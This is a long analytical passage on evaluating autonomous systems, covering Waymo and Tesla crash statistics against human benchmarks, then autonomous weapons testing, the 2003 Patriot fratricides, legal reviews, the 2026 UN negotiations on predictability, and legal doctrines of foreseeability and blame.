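Waymo's crash record at night is also hard to interpret, because nobody has published how many of its miles were driven in the dark. Some 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but its cars may also drive a larger share of their miles then. If half of Waymo's miles were in the dark, its 26 crashes in the dark would give a rate of 1.0 per million miles, below the 1.5 for daylight. If only a fifth were, the rate would be 2.6, almost three times the corresponding daylight rate. To judge how well the sensors work at night, an evaluator needs the mileage by lighting condition, which Waymo could supply.

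Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 cars that crashed, 31 were empty. About 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. If robotaxis add empty miles to the roads, they create more opportunities to hit other people. Fewer injuries are a benefit even if they result partly from empty seats, but they aren't evidence of better driving.

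The study is a preprint that IIHS has submitted to a journal. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but the mileage figures come from Waymo, and two of the researchers worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind.

### Results by type of crash

Some kinds of crash were too rare for a useful comparison.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
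|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

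The rear-end figures cover crashes between two vehicles. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) also cites the study's finding that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. This evidence is weaker because the interval extends just past 1, which means there may be no difference. A car that brakes for false alarms should get hit from behind more often. The data show no sign of that, though 13 crashes are too few to rule out a modest effect.

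Waymo's unfavorable cyclist figure is based on only three crashes in 50 million miles, compared with the roughly 2.5 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. One crash more or fewer would change the ratio of Waymo's crashes to human drivers' by 0.4.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. The study includes no comparable figure for human drivers, so readers can't compare fault directly.

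### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers reached similar conclusions in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. They counted only crashes with a reported injury, a deployed airbag or a suspected serious injury, so they didn't have to decide which minor crashes to include. Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark for all three. The largest reduction was at intersections, where its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than in the benchmark.

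The company's study and the IIHS study support each other's methods, but they aren't independent samples of Waymo's driving, because nearly all of the 50 million miles in one are also in the other. If Waymo's cars had fewer crashes in those years partly by luck, both studies would overstate how safe the cars are.

Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and three serious ones instead of 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

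The extra mileage has made some of the rarer crashes measurable. Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark, which suggests that the IIHS ratio of 1.19 was mostly noise. Rear-end crashes, whether the Waymo vehicle struck or was struck, showed the smallest reduction, at 48% compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. They account for 88 of the remaining injury crashes.

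Another possible weakness is that the latest count of serious crashes is incomplete. The percentages in Waymo's December 2025 edition imply three serious crashes in 170.7 million miles, the same number as in the earlier edition. Waymo therefore seems to have driven about 100 million more miles without a serious crash, when the benchmark would have predicted about 20. That may be true, but the company counts a crash as serious only after it has the police report, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The newest crashes are the most likely to lack a report.

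The choice of human data also affects the result, especially in San Francisco. Waymo raises the police-reported injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table compares Waymo's benchmark with the IIHS human rate after the same correction for under-reporting.

| | Waymo's human benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | IIHS human rate, corrected for under-reporting |
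|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, where human drivers crash more often. Waymo's benchmark is therefore a better match in principle. But against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's crash reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%, so a large part of the claimed benefit there depends on an adjustment that Waymo designed. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so an outside researcher could check the calculation by repeating it.

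Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the difference. However, Waymo's researchers helped write this study too.

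All these comparisons use the average driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a similar crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles for a comparable calculation. TechRadar's figure of 380,000 miles in a year is less than 1% of what Waymo had driven by the end of the IIHS study. At the human rate of 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, average drivers would have had one or two crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla's cars had none, their true rate could still be almost 8 per million miles, about twice the human rate.

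Tesla has also had employees supervise from inside the car on some robotaxi trips, so an evaluator needs separate mileage for trips with and without a supervisor. The hours of service also matter, because human crash rates are generally higher late at night. In early October 2026, Tesla extended its service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. A fair human benchmark for Tesla would therefore leave out the hours after the service closes.

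Even with enough miles, the quality of the federal reports could limit the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions, and some entirely. Without a description, an outsider can't tell whether a crash was a scraped bumper or the result of a serious mistake.

### Why deaths take far longer to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet may have none for years. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If there are no fatal crashes in n miles, the true rate per mile is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule follows from the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of no crashes in n miles at a rate of λ per mile is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5% gives λn = ln 20, which is about 3.

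IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, so the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The data were therefore consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from zero to almost three times the human rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² = 96, and at the human rate that would take 8.8 billion miles.

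Waymo's growth has made the first estimate out of date. In the four cities covered by both editions of its figures, its cars drove 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would drive 275 million miles in a year and a half. Waymo's total through June 2026 was just short of RAND's figure.

But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, so the rule of three no longer applies. The Los Angeles Times lists three. In San Francisco, one person died in a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died after being thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes.

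The Dallas crash came after June and outside the five cities, which leaves two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. At the IIHS human rate, average drivers would have had six. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as those drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6%. That is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of places. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths in these cities, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

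Leaving out the two crashes because the Waymo wasn't to blame would be misleading, since the human figure includes drivers who were hit by someone else. An evaluator would have to remove those crashes too.

Until autonomous cars have driven enough miles to compare death rates, serious injuries are the best substitute. The substitution is sensible if the machine reduces serious injuries and deaths in about the same proportion. That may not hold for a car that avoids ordinary mistakes at intersections but has a rare failure at high speed, where a crash is more likely to kill.

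### Whether a past record carries over

The record supports the claim that Waymo's driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average local driver on surface streets in five American cities with little or no snow. This claim covers only one operator within its operational design domain (ODD), and applying it to other roads, weather or software requires a further argument that the differences don't matter.

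Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets could not have shown whether its cars recognised a closed freeway lane. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another, a day later, tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The department called the cars' repeated entry into active work zones an immediate threat to public safety, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, including in Miami.

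**Cities and weather.** Little is known about serious crashes soon after a launch. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction because its cars had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The evidence on injuries of any severity is much stronger, with a rate 87% below its human benchmark. Waymo also operates in Denver, where its sensors and software will have to handle snow, which is absent from the published record.

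A crash record can also miss a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to update software that could drive them past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo said it had made an earlier update. Nobody was hurt, so the violations did not worsen the company's injury figures, although any of them could have killed a child.

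A software update can fix a fault in the whole fleet at once, but the cars then no longer run quite the same software as when they built up their good record. Waymo combines all its software versions when it calculates crash rates, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes from the current one in about 90 million miles, the fleet, which drives roughly 15 million miles a month, would still have about a 70% chance of getting through the first month without one. More frequent events would make a problem noticeable sooner. If the IIHS rate for reportable crashes doubled, there would be about 38 in a month instead of 19, which would be hard to overlook.

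Most of Waymo's crash record comes from Jaguar cars, but the company is now introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai, which is better equipped for snow. The Jaguars' record is a good reason to expect the Ojai to drive well, but the Ojai's sensors and braking need their own tests. A regulator can ask Waymo to report the Ojai's miles and crashes separately, and let the company expand the fleet in stages as evidence accumulates.

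## Judging an autonomous weapon before it is used

Waymo built up its cars' record over years on public streets, and regulators could let the fleet grow as evidence accumulated. Nobody can responsibly gather evidence about an autonomous weapon by releasing it over inhabited villages and counting its mistakes. A commander or legal adviser therefore has to judge the weapon mainly from tests, which predict how a machine will perform on a battlefield less reliably than how it will perform on a street.

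### Why tests tell us less about weapons

Opponents look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then create them. In a hypothetical example, target-recognition software fails in 1% of its test conditions, all with a tarpaulin over the vehicle's engine. If tarpaulins turned up only by chance, the software would fail about 1% of the time in use too. But an opponent who discovers the weakness can cover the engine of every vehicle. The average failure rate in tests is therefore a poor forecast of how often the weapon will fail against an opponent, and testers need people who are trying to defeat it.

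In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test of a robot designed to detect people. US Marines spent several days walking around the robot while engineers trained its software. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the software had learned what walking people look like.

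*Known Unknowns*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 UNIDIR report, explains how a weapon in working order can fail because of the data it receives. The data may be incomplete, as when smoke hides half a vehicle, or of poor quality, as when dust blurs the image. They may be false because the opponent has set up a decoy or is jamming the satellite navigation. They may also be unlike anything the designers prepared for, such as an ambulance with a welded cage. Combat makes all of these problems more likely at once. Holland Michel calls the resulting accidents "known unknowns" because militaries know only that some will happen.

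A weapon's setting also changes faster than a car's. A weapon that performed well in open desert may have to work in a town a month later, and the number of civilians on a road may triple overnight when people flee.

Carmakers must report crashes to the US government, but no public register lists each attack by an autonomous weapon, what its sensors detected and whom it hit. Anews notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A military has its own logs, but if the software classified a bus as an armoured vehicle, the log will contain the same mistake. To correct the log, somebody has to inspect the wreck, possibly in enemy territory.

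### Finding a few targets among many civilians

Lawful targets are usually rare compared with civilians, so a weapon can classify nearly every vehicle correctly and still attack mostly civilian ones. In a hypothetical example, a weapon examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets and 990 are civilian. Its designers can choose between two thresholds for reporting a target.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
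|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a lawful target | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of flagging a civilian vehicle | 2% | 0.1% |
| Lawful targets flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.8 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are lawful targets | 32% | 89% |

With the looser threshold, about two-thirds of the vehicles flagged are civilian. The stricter threshold misses 1.5 more targets but spares about 19 civilian vehicles.

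A supplier could truthfully advertise the weapon with the looser threshold as 98% accurate, since it classifies about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But a weapon that never attacked anything would be 99% accurate. An evaluator should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, together with the expected number of civilians for each target.

That ratio can change without any change to the weapon. If the same 10 targets are among 10,000 vehicles, the stricter threshold still flags 8 of them but also flags 10 civilian vehicles. The share of lawful targets among the flagged vehicles falls from 89% to 44%. A weapon that still reports 89% confidence, based on its tests, is then badly calibrated, even if its sensors work as well as before.

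By the rule of three, testers need to present the weapon with about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm to show that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. These vehicles have to resemble the ones found where the weapon will be used, including farm machinery, water tankers and pickup trucks with pipes on the roof.

The same calculation would apply to a soldier who wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles. But soldiers usually have other information, such as where a vehicle came from or who got out of it, and they can wait for more. To compare the two fairly, testers would present the soldier and the machine with the same traffic, give each the information they would have in real use, and count how many civilians each would have attacked.

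The laws of war require attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, but they don't specify whether an 11% chance of error counts as doubt.

### What "predictable" and "reliable" mean for a weapon

Holland Michel's earlier UNIDIR report, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs a task as well as it did in tests or previous use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. An autonomous system always has some operational unpredictability, even when nothing goes wrong, because militaries use such systems in places where they can't specify everything in advance.

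A landmine is an extreme case. Its technical predictability is high, since it explodes when somebody steps on it, but the soldier who buries it doesn't know whether that will be an enemy scout next week or a farmer in ten years. Better engineering can raise a weapon's technical predictability, but to predict whom it will attack, a commander also needs to know who will be there.

The report also distinguishes predictability from understandability. A gunner may know from long experience what a system will do without understanding why, and an engineer may understand the software but be unable to foresee the conditions it will face.

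The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood similarly treats reliability as relative to the task and the user. The weapon in the table might be reliable enough for attacking vehicles on a closed military road but not in a market town. It might also be reliable only if its crew knows that it confuses fuel tankers with missile launchers. A reliability figure from the manufacturer's own experts may therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform with tired 20-year-olds who have had two weeks of training. Testers should use the people who will operate the weapon.

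### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on its radar as aircraft or various kinds of missile. It can fire automatically or only after its crew approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have (*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). A jet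 descending to land could meet these criteria.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The object didn't answer an electronic identification signal, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died.

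The board noted that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

The person in control could therefore have prevented the attack in principle, but most of the crew's evidence came from the system that had made the mistake. Neither a missile nor a friendly jet with broken equipment sends an identification signal, so the missing signal was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

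**The F/A-18.** Ten days later, near Karbala in Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's fuller account in *Army of None* (2018), a battery reported an incoming missile that didn't exist, possibly because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Headquarters ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The crew meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew misjudged both what was in the sky and what the system would do next.

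The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed Patriot in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of data between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, whereas Iraq's were light. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through airspace that some 60 Patriot units were monitoring. The board pointed out that with millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely failure could occur.

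These figures are a real example of the rare-target problem. Two of the eleven missiles and aircraft in these engagements, or 18%, were friendly, even though Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties.

### When many weapons make the same mistake

Scharre argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a faulty autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type may do so at once. A soldier who misreads a scene usually makes that mistake alone.

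Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a particular civilian lorry for a rocket launcher. On average one of them will, and the chance that more than five will is about 1 in 2,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that 100 identical weapons share a flaw that makes all of them misclassify that lorry. The average is still one error, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100. Testers who look only at the average can't tell the two cases apart.

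The damage also depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. If 50 weapons each attack twice an hour and headquarters takes an hour and a half to spot the pattern, they can make 150 attacks before the recall. Releasing only five weapons would cut that to 15. Allowing each of the 50 weapons only one attack before it has to report back would limit the damage to 50 attacks, even if nobody noticed the error.

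Soldiers can share errors too. If an intelligence officer tells a brigade that white pickups belong to the enemy, many soldiers may shoot at white pickups. But each soldier can still notice children in the back of one, while copies of the same software will treat the same image the same way. As with cars, an update can correct a software error in every copy if engineers discover it and can get the update to the weapons.

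### Legal review and the US directive

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether they can limit its effects.

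Reviewers assessing a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon automates part of that choice, so they also have to assess how well it recognises targets where the military plans to use it. For this they need more than a technical description, including the false alarm rates, the test conditions and an estimate of how many civilians will be present. Their conclusion should specify the conditions under which the weapon is approved, much as an operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to operate.

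Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and several military powers, including the United States, Israel and India, haven't joined the protocol. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

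Software updates also complicate reviews, because a review of last year's version may no longer apply. The December 2025 draft from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for reviews of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In September 2026 the United States said it could not accept the equivalent clause, while Brazil called it "absolutely central", according to the United Nations transcript.

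The United States reviews autonomous weapons under its own Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

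Its requirements for testing address many of the problems above. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Testers must repeat their checks after changes to the software.

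Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems from this extra approval, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery that protects a base would probably be exempt. The exemption is understandable, since a crew can't discuss each of 20 incoming missiles, but the 2003 shootings involved this kind of system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the extra approval for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

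The directive sets no maximum false alarm rate. It sensibly lets "appropriate" judgment differ between a ship at sea and a drone over a town, but an outsider who doesn't see the tests can't tell what standard the officials applied.

### Limiting targets, area and duration

A commander can make a weapon's effects more foreseeable by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long, even without improving its software. Calculations for rare targets show how much these limits can help.

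**Area.** Suppose the commander confines the weapon in the table to a closed military road where 10 of the 20 vehicles are lawful targets. Even with the looser threshold, it will flag on average 9.5 targets and only 0.2 civilian vehicles, compared with almost 20 civilian vehicles among the original 1,000. In this case, confining the weapon to the road protects civilians more than the stricter threshold does.

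**Duration.** A weapon that circles for hours examines the same vehicles repeatedly. If each look has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 20 looks have about a 2% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰), which makes the stricter threshold as dangerous to civilians as the looser one. Errors caused by a gap in the training data don't add up like this, because the software will probably make the same judgement each time. A short mission also reduces the risk because the commander's information about who is in the area soon goes out of date.

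A weapon restricted to attacking tanks and air-defence radars has fewer civilian objects to confuse with its targets, because few civilians use either. But it may still correctly identify a tank and attack it while it is parked beside a school bus. Somebody therefore has to judge before the launch whether the expected harm to the children would be excessive, or be able to stop the attack.

The December 2025 draft would also have asked states to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. It called for ways to deactivate a weapon in time and safeguards against it significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during use.

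All such limits depend on the weapon keeping to them. If it locates itself by satellite and the opponent jams the signal, it may leave its permitted area without detecting the error. Testers should therefore check that the weapon keeps to its limits under attack and stops when it can't establish where it is.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Some risk to civilians will remain after the tests and limits, and someone has to decide whether it is too high. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues (2025) propose a method adapted from the way the UN's climate panel assesses risk. Assessors consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and what others can do in response. They then place each possible event on a grid of likelihood and severity, with thresholds that mark how much risk is tolerable.

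A gun that automatically shoots down missiles near a warship and a drone that finds and attacks vehicles in a town might misidentify objects equally often. But on the open sea the gun puts few civilians at risk, and its crew can switch it off, while the drone puts thousands of people at risk who may not know it is there. A threshold could therefore permit the gun and rule out the drone.

Blanchard and colleagues want a diverse forum to set the thresholds, but acknowledge that it is hard to define the community that should decide for the whole world. This is an important weakness because the people most at risk often live in countries with little influence over the weapon's owners. The likelihoods are also hard to estimate when opponents are looking for ways to cause failures. But a rough estimate that others can challenge is more useful than an officer's unexplained statement that the risk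 is acceptable.

### The dispute over wording in September 2026

In 2026, governments argued over whether an international text should require autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable. The December 2025 draft used neither word, but it called for those responsible to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects "adequately". It would also have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

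By the expert group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft had a clause on reliability and predictability that also covered explainability and traceability. Britain's delegate said traceability here meant being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine supported the clause, and its delegate said any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable weapon.

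On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a compromise. According to United Nations transcripts, he said some delegations objected to the terms because the laws of war don't define them, while many others considered the paragraph very important. In the new version, he dropped "explainable", kept "predictable" and "traceable", and asked for weapons to work in an "adequately reliable" manner.

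The debate that afternoon divided roughly into three positions:

- The United States preferred to delete the clause, though it was willing to work on the concepts and wanted to tie them more closely to compliance with the laws of war. Israel supported deletion because it found the standards unclear, especially "traceable".
- Türkiye wanted a qualifier for "predictable" too. Its delegate argued that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, including a human operator.
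- Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Panama, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the concepts, and several were open to qualifiers. Pakistan said it was not asking for absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could assess harm to civilians without being able to predict a weapon's effects.

Türkiye's objection is correct but incomplete, and the treaty's supporters had largely accepted it. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), asked for a ban only on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. But "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies who is predicting, what they know and how often they may be wrong. A participant from Nottingham University defined the four terms, describing predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's behaviour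 under foreseeable conditions of use.

A lack of explainability may be the least serious shortcoming of an autonomous weapon for the people who use it. Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters, and could even make users trust a system too much. A commander can't undo a weapon's bad decision after the attack, even with a clear explanation of it.

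The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock to stay within the session. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text contains none of the four terms. It also leaves out design and development, and refers only to humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding.

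Part of the idea remains. When the chair presented the report a week later, he said that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But people can understand a weapon that is unreliable. A commander could know, for example, that two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. The existing laws of war should then stop her from using it in that way, but the new text no longer requires the weapon itself to be reliable.

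### The Review Conference and the positions of states

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The expert group will develop the instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. A News quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that this path is "still open".

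The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others.

The United States prefers national guidelines, such as Directive 3000.09, to binding international rules. It sought flexibility in the September text, including on how people exercise judgement. The directive can be more detailed than a treaty, but the Pentagon can also change it on its own.

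In September, Russia's delegation said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that people must keep control, but wants each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could help attackers comply with the laws of war. *ΟΗΕ* (2026), published by the Greek outlet InfoCom, cites diplomats who said that some formal sessions in November were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

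Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules but failed to win consensus. Unpredictability is one of the main concerns of states that support a treaty. At a UN meeting in May 2025, most of the states that called for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

Figures for how many states support a treaty differ because they measure different things. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC's figure of 163 refers to states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October. None of these majorities is enough under the convention, because its 128 members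 decide by consensus, which allows a single objection to block a proposal.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and concluded a treaty in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set clear rules on predictability that don't bind some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

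## Deciding who is responsible for the uncertainty that remains

A machine can pass every test its developers thought of and still kill somebody. Whether anyone is to blame depends largely on what people knew beforehand. Under what philosophers call the knowledge condition, a person is usually to blame for a harm only if they foresaw it or should have foreseen it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who is handling a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths but isn't morally responsible for them, though she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Her job includes duties such as checking the tube for cracks. If she skips the check and the tube leaks, she can be to blame even though she didn't know about the crack.

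Developers of autonomous machines rarely want to hurt bystanders, so disputes about blame usually turn on what they should have known.

### What people could have known

Courts dealt with this problem long before there were self-driving cars, and their decisions help to separate three kinds of harm.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal found that a hospital was not negligent for harm nobody could have foreseen. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after the hospital gave them a spinal anaesthetic from glass ampoules stored in disinfectant. The disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see, and nobody knew at the time that this could happen. Lord Denning warned against judging the accident by what was known in 1954.

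A defendant can be liable for harm that was foreseeable in kind but not in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not.

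Not knowing about a fault is a poor excuse if a reasonable check would have revealed it. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if its cost B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. For example, a developer might be able to spend £200,000 on a test that would find a fault four times out of five. If there is a 2% chance that the fault exists and will cause £50 million of harm, the test prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × £50 million = £800,000, so the developer should run it. The formula is less helpful when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, and many people object to putting a price on lives.

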